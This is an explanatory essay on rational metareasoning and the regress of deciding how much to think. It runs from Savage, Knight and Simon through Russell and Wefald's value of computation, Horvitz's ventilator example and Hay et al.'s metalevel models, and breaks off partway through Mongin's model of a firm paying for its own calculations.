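# Rational metareasoning and the regress of optimizing one's own optimizer

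## Why does deciding how to think cost anything?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. It involves choosing which calculations to make and deciding when to stop calculating and act. Thinking takes hours that a person could have spent on something else, or processor time on a computer, so even a correct answer can take more time to find than it is worth. Metareasoning is rational when it weighs the benefit of further thought against the time it would take, whereas the standard theory of rational choice ignores that time.

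That theory is expected utility theory, in which an agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If value is measured in euros, a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two in three, the expected value falls to zero. The procedure subtracts nothing for the effort of calculating.

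In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's main architects, pointed out an odd consequence. Suppose someone has to bet money on a digit very far down the decimal expansion of pi. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. The bettor must therefore compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

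Suppose a bettor wins €10 for naming the right digit. If all ten digits seem equally likely, a guess is worth €1 and knowing the digit is worth €10. Computing the digit is then worth at most €9, so if it would take a week, guessing is more sensible. But the theory does not allow the bettor to treat the digits as equally likely. If the digit is 7, the bettor must give 7 probability one and every other digit probability zero. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and it rules out the uncertainty that could make the computation worthwhile.

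The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes several ways around the requirement. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but withholds some of the information, so that the bettor can without contradiction be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. Others keep omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a real person's probabilities fall short of it. Both approaches allow for a bettor who does not know the digit, but they don't settle how much work the bettor should put into finding it, which is what Savage wanted to know. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or the attempt would end in paradox. He suspected paradox but admitted that he could not prove it.

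### Two levels of thinking

A woman selling her house has an offer that lapses on Friday. She thinks about what the house down the road fetched, how much tax she will owe, and how likely a better offer is. This is the object level, the reasoning directly about what to do in the world. She also has to choose which of these questions to work on and when to stop and give the buyer an answer. The process that makes those choices is the metalevel, and its reasoning is called metareasoning. If she sees that the tax calculation would take an evening and could not change her answer, she can skip it. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in her final decision from doing it, minus what she loses by spending time and effort on it, so the tax calculation has negative value.

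Noticing this also took her some thought, because deciding how to think is itself thinking. It may have taken only a few seconds and saved her an evening, which was worthwhile, but those seconds still came out of the time she had for thinking.

Waiting for another buyer would be a different sort of expense, because it would bring in new facts, whereas the tax calculation only draws conclusions from facts the seller already has. Economists have long included the cost of information in their models. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist John Conlisk (1996) finds it curious that they mostly avoided the cost of deliberation, since information and deliberation go into a decision in much the same way. It can be hard for an observer to tell which one was lacking. Conlisk once walked into a post while watching a bird. His family called it a dumb move, but an economist could have replied that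 posts are sparse enough to make it a reasonable risk under imperfect information. Imperfect information can't excuse Savage's bettor, who already has all the facts needed to determine the digit but hasn't done the calculation.

### Knight's berries and Simon's satisficers

Frank Knight noticed the problem long before Savage. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he discusses the textbook example of a boy who picks and eats berries until one more is not worth the effort. Knight doubts that the boy deliberates much, and adds in a footnote that this is no criticism of him, because "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" wherever deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Another footnote gives a better example. People eat bread until they are full because working out the ideal place to stop would take more effort, and the ideal is close to fullness anyway. The argument depends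 largely on that closeness, and the same reasoning would favour doing the calculation where a crude rule misses by a lot.

Knight did not think the point did much harm to economics, because individuals' lapses tend to offset each other in a large market. This offsetting does not help a single agent making a single decision. The psychologist Tim Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, finds that Knight's account of decision making had much in common with Herbert Simon's from the 1950s. Simon, an American social scientist who also worked on artificial intelligence, had taken Knight's graduate course at the University of Chicago.

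Simon made central what Knight had left in footnotes. In 1955 he set the task of replacing the all-knowing "economic man" of theory with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He soon named the idea bounded rationality. It changed what the word "rational" applies to. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, given the prices of foods, the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits has one substantively rational answer, however anyone arrives at it. A student of procedural rationality looks instead at the method and how much computing it takes.

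The two views are compatible for the diet problem, because a standard method finds the answer. They diverge for the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Checking every route would find the shortest one, but twenty cities already allow about 60 million billion routes, so telling the salesman to take the shortest doesn't help him find it. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for problems like this has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

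Simon saw the same thing in business. After the Second World War, a number of large American companies invited young economists to watch how they made decisions. The economists found that managers needed someone to invent a way to measure what one more dollar of research or advertising brought in, rather than advice to "set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue", the textbook rule for the most profitable level of output.

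Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, follow him in defining it as searching, without optimizing, for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough. Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, uses house sales to compare two rules for ending a search. An optimizing seller waits until the cost of waiting a little longer equals the improvement she expects from it. A satisficing seller stops when the best offer passes her aspiration level, which moves gradually toward the offers she has been getting. She might begin by holding out for €300,000, receive offers of €270,000 and then €280,000, lower her aspiration level to €285,000, and sell to the next buyer, who offers €287,000.

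The satisficer can work from the offers she has already had, without the forecast of future offers that the optimizer needs, so her rule takes much less computation. Simon thought a similar rule governs expert thinking. Studies of strong chess players, which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot pioneered, found that they seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the game before moving. They form an aspiration for the position, revise it as they search, and stop when they find a move that meets it. According to Simon, solving chess exactly by the standard game-theoretic method would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

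Satisficing is useful even to capable people, though Simon at first described satisficers as people who "have not the wits to maximize". Engineers who train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, often care about several measures and have no sound way to combine them into one. They may then maximize accuracy alone and accept any false-positive rate and running time within preset limits.

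Satisficing does not guarantee that the standard is set at the right level. If the seller sets it too low, she accepts less than she could have got, and if she sets it too high and never lowers it, she doesn't sell the house. Simon's sliding level is a sensible way to adjust the standard as evidence comes in, but whether it is the best way, given the effort of finding a better one, is again a question for the metalevel.

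### How much thought is enough?

In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called a decision "optimally imperfect" when the marginal cost of more refined calculation equals its marginal expected yield. Under this rule, a decision-maker keeps refining a decision only while the next refinement is expected to yield more than it costs.

Say the seller can study the local market before she replies. She expects the first hour of study to improve her result by €400, the second by €200, the third by €100 and the fourth by €50, and she values an hour of her time at €80. She should study for three hours, which she expects to bring in €700 at a cost of €240, leaving her €460 ahead. Her decision will still be imperfect, but a fourth hour spent improving it would leave her €30 worse off.

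Baumol and Quandt wrote that one can "easily formulate" the condition. As Conlisk remarks, they did not in fact present a model of it, and few economists have done so since. Conlisk sketches one. Let T be the effort that goes into deliberating and C the cost of a unit of effort. Let X(T) be the decision that comes out after that much effort, and Π the payoff from a decision. The agent then chooses T to make this quantity as large as possible, where E stands for the expected value:

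E[Π(X(T))] − C × T

If effort varies smoothly and some deliberation is worth doing, the best T is the point where one more unit of deliberation adds exactly C to the expected payoff, which is Baumol and Quandt's condition. If C is zero, the agent deliberates without limit and reaches the perfect decision of the standard theory. If C is high enough, the agent doesn't deliberate at all and uses a rule of thumb, like Knight's bread eater. In between, the decision is a mixture of habit, thought and luck, in proportions that depend on C.

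The seller's calculation relies on an expected gain of €100 from the third hour, but nobody gave her that figure. To estimate it, she would have to know something about how her own study tends to go, how far off her first impression is likely to be, and how much money depends on the difference. Conlisk asks why someone who cannot solve the original problem should be able to solve the problem of how much to think about it, which is often more complicated. Working out what the third hour is worth also takes time, and she could ask whether that time is well spent.

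In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman describes an agent who can take either $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, and the right choice follows from it, but without a suitable program the agent may have no idea which choice that is. Trying to test the number first therefore becomes a third option. But the agent may not know whether a pocket calculator can do the test, or how long it would take. A book of algorithms might help, but buying it is another option of uncertain value. Each time the agent adds options for resolving a doubt, those options raise new doubts.

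Savage anticipated this problem in 1954, thirteen years before the puzzle about pi. He considered treating calculation as an act that a person has to decide on like any other, but suspected that the attempt would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The first question is whether he was right that choosing how to decide starts an endless regress, in which every choice requires another choice that also takes time and effort. If he was, how does anybody ever rationally begin to act?

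The second question is whether improving one's own thinking must at some point take more effort than it is worth, so that a rational agent leaves parts of itself worse than they could be. It arises because thinking can change how an agent makes later decisions as well as settle the current one. Conlisk treats part of the cost of schooling as a general payment for learning to think, which the student recovers over many decisions and many years. An hour that the house seller spends on the tax sum helps her once, while an hour she spends learning to do such sums faster helps her every time she does another. This second kind of effort is self-improvement search, which means looking for changes to one's own procedures, including the procedures used in the search. Because the gains repeat, the search can be worth far more effort than any single decision would justify. But it draws on the same limited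 supply of thought, and an agent that has already made the easy improvements has only those that take more effort left to look for.

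## How can an agent value one more step of thought?

The house seller could have stopped studying at the right hour if she had known what each further hour would add. In the late 1980s, two groups of computer scientists worked out how an agent might estimate this. At Berkeley, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wanted game-playing programs to choose which lines of play to examine. At Stanford, Eric Horvitz and colleagues wanted a medical program to detect when it had analysed a patient's condition for long enough. Both groups treated a computation as an action that uses resources and has consequences, so they could rank it against other actions by expected utility. They could also ask which computation to run next, whereas Conlisk's formula covers only the total amount of effort.

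In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out what a person should pay to learn a fact before choosing. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations* that James Matheson extended this reasoning to computation in 1968, and that I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good also introduced the terms Type I and Type II rationality, which Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) adopt in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. An agent with Type I rationality follows decision theory regardless of the time and resources that thinking takes, while an agent with Type II rationality takes them into account.

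### Thought that can change a choice

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth either 14 or 4, with equal chance, so its expected value is 9. If the agent has to act now, it should take A.

Now suppose that a computation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the answer is 14, and the agent switches to B. The other half it is 4, and the agent stays with A, which is worth 10. The expected payoff is then 12, which is 2 more than without the computation. If running the computation reduces the payoff by 1, the agent still gains 1 and should run it. If running it reduces the payoff by 3, the agent should take A without thinking further.

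Russell and Wefald turned this into a general rule in their 1989 paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and in a book, *Do the Right Thing*. In the notation that Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, takes from the book, the value of a computation S is:

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

Here α is the action the agent would take now, and α_S is the action it would take after running S. U is the utility of an action, |S| is the time S takes, and TC is the cost of that time. In the example, α is A. If B turns out to be worth 14, the value of the computation is 14 − 10 − 1 = 3. If B turns out to be worth 4, the agent still takes A, and the value is 10 − 10 − 1 = −1. The average of the two is 1, as before.

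The agent can't know in advance which case it is in, and usually it doesn't know the true utilities afterwards either, only estimates that the computation revises. So it works with the computation's expected value. It takes the highest estimate it would hold after each possible result, averages these by probability, and subtracts its present estimate for α and the utility lost to the delay. The ideal control rule is to keep running whichever computation has the highest expected value until none has a positive expected value, and then take the action that looks best.

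When the computation concerns a single rival to the current best action, the expected gain has a simple form. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives it as an integral, which in slightly different letters is:

∫ (x − m) p(x) dx, taken from x = m upwards

The current best action has value m, and p(x) is the probability density of x, the new estimate of the rival action's value. If x is above m, the agent switches to the rival and gains x − m. If x is lower, the choice stays the same and the agent gains nothing. In the example, m is 10 and the only estimate above it is 14, which has probability one half, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

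The gain depends heavily on how uncertain the agent is about B's value. If B were worth either 9.5 or 8.5, its expected value would still be 9, but neither result would make the agent prefer B to A, so the agent would gain nothing from the computation. The same was true of the house seller's tax sum.

Computations about the current favourite can also be valuable if they might change the agent's choice. Suppose A is worth 16 or 4 with equal chance, which still averages 10, and B is worth 9. An agent that learns A's value before choosing will take A when it is worth 16 and B otherwise, for an average of 12.5. The computation therefore gains 2.5 on average, even though half the time it confirms the original choice.

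Subtracting the cost of time as a separate term assumes that the cost depends only on how long the computation takes, not on what the agent ends up doing. This is roughly true in a game with a clock but often false in medicine, and Horvitz's group started from a medical case where it was false.

### A patient short of breath

A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. A program advising the doctors must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure could lead to cardiac arrest. If she has only mild distress, the ventilator could harm her, since weaning a patient with severe lung disease off the machine can take a long time and exposes her to pneumonia.

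The program estimates the probability of failure from a belief network, a set of medical propositions linked by probabilities. The time needed for exact calculation can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the program narrows down the answer gradually and can stop at any moment to make a recommendation.

Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the net change in total utility that the agent expects from spending more resources on thinking. If the utility of the result and the cost of inference simply add up, this is:

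EVC(r′) = [Σ u_o(v′) p(v′ | r′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)]

Here r is the resources used so far, such as time and memory, and r′ is the total after more computation. The present result has quality v, and v′ is a quality it might have later. The function u_o gives the utility of a result of a given quality, u_i gives the utility lost by using resources, and p(v′ | r′) is the probability of reaching quality v′ with resources r′. The sum runs over all possible v′. The first bracket is the expected improvement and the second is the extra loss from using more resources, as in Russell and Wefald's formula. The more general version uses a single utility for result and resources together, so the harm from delay can depend on the patient's condition.

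Suppose, with invented numbers, that utility runs from 0 to 100. A patient in failure scores 80 with the ventilator and 20 without it, while a patient not in failure scores 70 with it and 100 without it. The two recommendations have equal expected utility when the probability of failure is one third. Above that, the program should recommend the ventilator.

Suppose the program has not finished its calculation, but expects the final probability to be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chance. If it has to answer now, it should use the average, 0.3, and advise against the ventilator, for an expected score of 76. If it could finish instantly, it would advise against the ventilator at 0.1, for a score of 92, and in favour at 0.5, for a score of 75. These scores average 83.5. Horvitz and colleagues call the difference, 7.5, the expected value of perfect computation. No further inference about this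 probability can be worth more than that.

But the calculation takes time, and in their model waiting hurts only a patient who is in failure. Suppose that by the time the program finishes, treating a failing patient scores 74 instead of 80. The average falls from 83.5 to 82, and the computation is worth 6. If the delay brought that score down to 50, the threshold for treatment would rise from one third to one half. Even at a probability of 0.5, the ventilator would then be no better than leaving her without it, so the computation would be worth nothing. Subtracting a fixed amount per minute, the same for every patient and every recommendation, would not capture this effect.

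### One step at a time

Both formulas are easy to apply when the agent runs one computation and then acts. But most thinking consists of many small steps, and a step may be useful mainly because of the steps that follow it. To allow for this, Russell and Wefald's general theory defines the utility of a partial computation S as an average over all the ways the agent might go on thinking before it acts, weighted by the probability of each. The agent therefore has to predict its own later thinking to value the first step.

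They made two assumptions to avoid this. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares only single steps, not sequences of them. Under the single-step assumption, it values each step as if it would have to act immediately afterwards. Later authors often call a policy that makes both assumptions "meta-greedy" or "myopic."

Such a policy fails in the following simple case. Action A is again worth 10, but action B is now worth the sum of two unknown numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 6. Learning either number subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff.

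B has an expected value of 6. If the agent learns that the first number is 0, B's expected value drops to 3. If the first number is 6, it rises to 9, still below A's value of 10. The agent takes A either way. The same is true of the second number, so under the single-step assumption each computation has a value of −0.1, and the agent takes A without thinking.

Yet B is worth 12 when both numbers are 6, which happens a quarter of the time. An agent that learned both would gain 2 in those cases, or 0.5 on average. It doesn't always need the second number, because if the first is 0, B can be worth at most 6 and the agent can stop. Learning each number reduces the gain by 0.1, and the agent learns the second only half the time, so the average reduction is 0.15 and the net gain is 0.35. Treating the two computations as one large step would also help, but the agent would then always learn both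 numbers, which reduces the gain by 0.2 and leaves 0.3.

Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in the abstract of the 1989 paper that relies on it. Callaway, Gul and colleagues state in *Learning to select computations* that a policy that looks one step ahead is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. When returns rise before they fall, the agent thinks too little. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Leaving people in the storm's path is so harmful that one reassuring simulation could never persuade her to call off an evacuation, although two or more could.

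They also measured how much the assumption lowers performance. An agent chose among two to five actions with unknown success rates and could run simulated trials before deciding, with a deduction from its score for each trial. After deductions, the best possible policy averaged 0.66 and the one-step policy averaged 0.60. A policy of always thinking for as long as allowed averaged 0.20. In problems of this type, stopping somewhat too early lowered the score far less than always using all the allowed thinking time.

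### Planning a course of thought

To avoid the one-step error, an agent has to treat its thinking as a sequence in which each result affects what to think about next. Hay and colleagues do this with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. For a delivery robot, the states might be its positions in a building, and the actions might be the directions it can drive.

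In a metelevel version of this model, the states are states of knowledge. Each one records the results of all the computations the agent has run so far. The actions are the computations still available, plus one more, which is to stop and act. Each computation has a reward of −c, its cost, and moves the agent to a new state with the probability that the agent assigns to that result. Stopping earns the highest expected utility among the real actions, given what the agent then knows. A policy is a rule that picks a computation, or stopping, in every state. Hay and colleagues prove that its value is:

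E[max_i μ_i(S_N) − cN]

N is the number of computations the agent runs before it stops, S_N is its state of knowledge at that point, and μ_i is the expected utility of action i in that state. The expression closely resembles Conlisk's, but the agent no longer fixes the amount of effort in advance, because N depends on what it finds out along the way.

An agent can solve small problems of this kind by working backwards. In the two-number example, suppose it has already learned that the first number is 6. Acting now gives 10. Learning the second number gives 12 or 10, an average of 11, minus a penalty of 0.1 for the step of thought, so this state is worth 10.9. If the first number is 0, the agent should stop, and the state is worth 10. At the beginning, learning the first number leads to each of these states half the time. Their average is 10.45, so after the 0.1 penalty this step is worth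 10.35. Acting at once gives 10, so the agent should think, and the advantage is the 0.35 found above.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of metacognition to language models, gives the same reason for using this model in planning: the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on whether the agent will later explore the others.

Hay and colleagues also show that whenever the one-step policy recommends some computation, the optimal policy does too, so an agent that follows the one-step policy may stop too early but never thinks for too long. They propose a compromise, the blinkered policy, which considers any number of computations in a row as long as they all concern the same action. That would be enough for the two-number problem, where both unknowns belong to B. In a test with 25 actions, the blinkered policy clearly beat the other policies they tried,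 while the one-step policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

One of their counterintuitive results is that an agent following the best policy can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. The agent can simulate the second action as often as it likes, for a small fee each time. Every success doubles the odds that the higher rate is the true one, and every failure halves them, so a success and a failure cancel out. An agent that has seen one of each knows no more than it did at the start and has just as good a reason to continue. If the fee is low enough, the best policy is to continue until one kind of result leads by two, which may not happen within any fixed number of simulations.

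The total cost of computation can therefore exceed the stakes even if the agent makes no mistake at any step, because it can't recover costs it has already incurred. But the expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information (the gain from learning everything at once at no cost) divided by the cost of one computation. In the two-number problem this limit is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the best policy runs 1.5 computations on average.

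### Simulated trials and real ones

The theory of bandit problems is more familiar and seems to address the same question. In a bandit problem, a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play. Each pull earns money and also gives information about that machine. Bandit algorithms had been very successful in programs for the board game Go, which choose a move by simulating many games from the current position. The leading method, UCT, treats each possible move as a slot machine and each simulated game as a pull.

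According to Hay and colleagues, choosing which move to simulate is not a bandit problem. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but a program that simulates a bad move loses only the simulation time, which is usually the same for good and bad moves. Only the move it finally plays counts in the game. Bandit algorithms therefore too rarely simulate moves that currently look poor, even where a closer look could change the decision. They also have no rule for stopping, because they are designed for a gambler who plays forever, whereas a program has to make its move.

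The mathematics also differs from that of the classic bandit problem, where the gambler can score each machine using only that machine's own record and then always play the one with the highest score. Such scores may not exist for computations. Hay and colleagues demonstrate this with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Learning the value of either of the first two reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2.

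The value of thinking about one option can depend on what the others are worth. If the known option is worth 0, the agent does best to investigate the first option first, for a net gain of 0.05 over acting at once, compared with about 0.01 if it starts with the second. If the known option is worth 1, the agent does better to start with the second, for a net gain of 0.2, compared with about 0.14 if it starts with the first. The first two options are the same in both cases, but in the second case the agent has a better fallback, so it loses less if the second option disappoints.

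To test whether the distinction matters in play, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it used the estimated value of information to choose which first moves to simulate. They kept UCT for the later moves in each simulation, for which they had no better method. The program also stopped early when further simulations seemed worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later turns. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version.

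### The Othello test

Russell and Wefald tested their theory on the board game Othello by playing their program, MGSS*, against alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. An alpha-beta program searches a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. It skips branches that provably cannot affect its choice of move and searches all the others to full depth.

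MGSS* searched one step at a time, with no fixed depth. Each step expanded one position at the edge of the search by generating all the moves available from it. The program estimated the value of expanding each such position, using statistics from Othello on how much a position's score tends to change when a program looks one move further. It expanded the position with the highest value, and made its move when no expansion seemed worth the time. Expanding a position that could not affect the choice of move had no value, so the program skipped hopeless branches much as alpha-beta does. It could also skip branches that were unlikely to matter.

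The results improved from one version to the next. The first version only "appears to rival" alpha-beta, according to the abstract of a 1988 report reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Eric Wefald*. A year later, Russell and Wefald reported that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function and expanded significantly fewer positions. Wefald died in a car accident in August 1989, and Russell published the next version, MGSS2, alone.

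MGSS2 generates moves one at a time, which allows a kind of satisficing, since a few of the opponent's replies are often enough to judge a position. If the program has examined six of ten replies, it estimates how likely it is that at least one of the other four is worse for it than those six. If each has a 10% chance of being worse, that probability is 34%, and the program weighs it against the time needed to examine more replies.

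Russell reports the number of positions, or nodes, that MGSS2 and alpha-beta used in two tournaments. Against alpha-beta looking two moves ahead, each side won eight games, and MGSS2 used 9,280 nodes while alpha-beta used 44,866. Against alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, MGSS2 won six games and lost two. It used 76,371 nodes while alpha-beta used 4,640,323, or about 60 times as many. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, since two equal players would produce a score at least that favourable to MGSS2 about one time in seven. Russell had also set the cost of time in each tournament so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, so the striking result is how few nodes it needed.

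Counting nodes does not measure running time, however. Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, credits Russell and Wefald with the first principled criterion for when to stop searching, but judges that MGSS* could not compete with alpha-beta in running time, because the work of choosing what to expand grew faster than the search tree. Frank also attributes the limited search depth of MGSS* to the single-step assumption. Once no single expansion could change the move, the program had to stop, as the agent does in the two-number example. A later method by Eric Baum and Warren Smith dropped the assumption and could search further.

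### The appraisal also takes thought

The gap between nodes and time in Othello reflects the time spent estimating what each computation is worth, which the formulas leave out. Russell concedes that the full expression for MGSS2 is "not that easy to evaluate on the fly". The program used precomputed tables and approximated the hardest part of the integral. Russell also suggested that programs could learn the value of some computations from experience, and engineers have since taken this approach much further.

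In the first example, the computation that reveals B raises the expected payoff from 10 to 12 but subtracts 1, for a net gain of 1. If the agent must first work out whether the computation is worth running, and doing so subtracts another 1.2, its expected net payoff is 12 − 2.2 = 9.8. It would have had 10 by taking A without any thought, or an expected 11 by running the computation without appraising it.

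Working out the value of more thought can itself take a lot of computation. For a choice between an option with a known value and one with an unknown success rate, Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of a simulation as a fraction of the value of a success. That is 22 simulations if c is 0.01, and 247 if it is 0.001. The time needed to compute the policy grows with the square of 1/c, so planning can take a hundred times as long when c is ten times smaller. Such planning makes most sense when each simulation is costly or the decision is critical. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that selecting deliberations is computationally hard in three settings that most practical systems would face.

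Appraisal can still be worthwhile when its result could change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether revealing B will use up 1 or 3 units of value, and considers both equally likely. If it reveals B regardless, it gains 2 and uses up 2 on average, so it might as well take A. If it could first find out which amount applies, it would reveal B only when the amount is 1, for an average net gain of 0.5. Finding out is therefore worthwhile if it uses up 0.2, but not if it uses up 1.2. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) study the general problem of how an agent should divide its resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. But working out that division, like working out the figure of 0.5, takes time from the same supply.

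## Is there an endless regress in deciding how to decide?

Deciding how to think also takes thought, which creates a sequence of problems that Conlisk describes with a simple notation. P is the original decision problem, as it would be if thinking were free. The operation F adds to a problem the cost of solving it, so F(P) is the problem of deciding how much thought to give P. But F(P) leaves out the cost of solving F(P) itself. Adding that cost gives a third problem, F(F(P)), which has its own cost, and so on.

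To make F(P) definite, Conlisk has to describe how effort turns into a decision. He uses what he calls a deliberation technology:

X(T) = G(T, X*, X₀, u)

X* is the perfect decision, and X₀ is a rule of thumb that the agent can apply without thinking. As in Conlisk's earlier formula, T is the effort and X(T) is the resulting decision. He includes the last term, a random disturbance u, because an agent that could predict exactly where its thinking would lead would already know the answer. With no effort, the decision is X₀. More effort reduces the expected squared distance from X*, and unlimited effort reaches X*. Conlisk admits that this doesn't look much like human cognition, but economists also use production functions that don't look much like a factory floor.

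Suppose a shopkeeper sets a product's price once a year. If she misses the best price by some number of cents, she loses the square of that number in euros. Her usual price is 20 cents off, which loses her €400. Leaving out the random part, suppose each day she spends studying her sales costs her €30 and halves the miss, so the loss from mispricing falls to €100, then €25, then €6.25. Including the cost of study, her total loss is €400 with no study, €130 after one day, €85 after two and €96.25 after three. The answer to F(P) is two days, which leaves her price 5 cents off.

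Like the house seller, she has to estimate these figures first, which leads to F(F(P)). If estimating them takes another day, her total loss rises to €115. That is less than the €130 she would have lost by guessing that one day was enough, but more than the €96.25 she would have lost by guessing three. So the value of the estimate depends on how good her guess would have been, which she would also have to estimate.

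Conlisk sees no reason to think that such sequences often converge, or that the limit, if there is one, would describe an actual decision maker. The economist Sidney Winter had suspected in 1975 that an optimization covering its own costs would run into the logical difficulties of self-reference. Conlisk concludes that something other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation, has to end the sequence. He quotes the economist Leif Johansen, who wrote in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

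For practical modelling, Conlisk recommends stopping at F(P). He thinks it sensible to ask what the perfect decision is and how much effort to spend on approximating it, but finds it "overly convoluted" to ask how much effort to spend on deciding how much effort to spend. This is a judgement about which questions deserve an economist's attention, and it doesn't show that the costs beyond F(P) are small. For the shopkeeper, they could be as large as the cost of a day's study.

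Conlisk also considers a better defence, that an agent who meets similar problems repeatedly might learn from experience how much to think, as the shopkeeper could over many years. But the problems would have to stay difficult, the best amount of effort would have to stay the same, and she would have to settle on it. He calls these conditions delicate and says that a modeller may have to defend F(P) as a mere compromise.

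In *Cognitive Economics*, the economist Miles Kimball describes a similar way out, in which an agent thinks carefully, once in a long while, about how carefully to think about a common type of decision. He holds that working out how long to think is almost always strictly harder than the original decision. That is plausible if the agent wants the exact optimum, but a rough answer can be much easier to find. The house seller, for example, needed only a few seconds to see that her tax sum was irrelevant.

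### An endless sequence can be harmless

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. A person can also plan well or badly, so on this view intelligent planning requires earlier intelligent planning, and so on without end. Ryle thought this reduced the view to absurdity.

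Mongin (2000) replies in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that pointing to an infinite series is not enough, because some usable ideas also involve one. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the rules, knows that the other player knows them, knows that the other player knows this, and so on. Perhaps no finite number of these statements captures the whole assumption, but it isn't absurd. If someone reads the rules aloud to both players together, they have common knowledge at once, without working through the series.

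Game theorists also call a strategy rationalizable if it is a best reply to some strategy of the opponent, which is a best reply to some strategy of the first player, and so on, possibly forever. Both ideas have equivalent definitions that do not mention infinity.

Mongin therefore treats a regress as a sequence and asks whether it converges. A regress of decisions is harmless if, from some level on, the agent's principle always recommends the same thing, and vicious otherwise. If the shopkeeper's principle recommended studying for two days at F(F(P)) and every later problem, she could stop at F(P) without losing anything. Whether it would depends on the costs at each level, so the fact that she can keep asking the question doesn't show whether the regress is harmless or vicious.

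### A firm that pays for its own calculations

Mongin applies this test to optimization, using a simplified version of a model he built with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm faces a wage e, makes a decision d about how many workers to hire, and earns a profit U(e, d). A first-level rule, r₁, assigns a decision to every possible wage. The best first-level rule, r₁*, assigns the most profitable decision to each wage.

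The firm employs programmers to work out these decisions, and pays them the same wage. Using a rule therefore has a cost, C₁(e, r₁). At the second level, the firm takes this cost into account and looks, at each wage, for the rule that maximizes:

U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁)

A second-level rule, r₂, assigns a first-level rule to every wage. The firm must also pay programmers to work out r₂, but it counts this cost, C₂, only at the third level. As Mongin writes, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost," so the cost of each level's rule is counted only at the next level up.

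He then assumes that, at every level, a rule with more distinct outputs costs more than a rule with fewer. The least costly rules are constant ones, which give the same output at every wage. So either r₁* is constant or the regress does not converge at any wage.

The proof is short, and an example with two wages and two decisions shows how it works. The firm's profits, before it pays the programmers, are:

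| | Hire 10 | Hire 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage | 70 | 100 |
| High wage | 40 | 10 |

The best first-level rule is to hire 20 workers when the wage is low and 10 when it is high. Suppose this rule costs 8 because it has two outputs, while a constant rule costs 3.

At the low wage, r₁* brings in 100 − 8 = 92, while the constant rule "always hire 20" brings in 100 − 3 = 97. At the high wage, r₁* brings in 32 and "always hire 10" brings in 37. So at the second level the firm drops r₁* at both wages. But it picks a different constant rule at each wage, so its second-level rule also has two outputs. At the third level the firm counts the cost of those two outputs and replaces the second-level rule with a constant one for the same reason, and this repeats at every later level. If r₁* had been constant, the firm would have found nothing cheaper at the second level and the regress would have stopped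 there.

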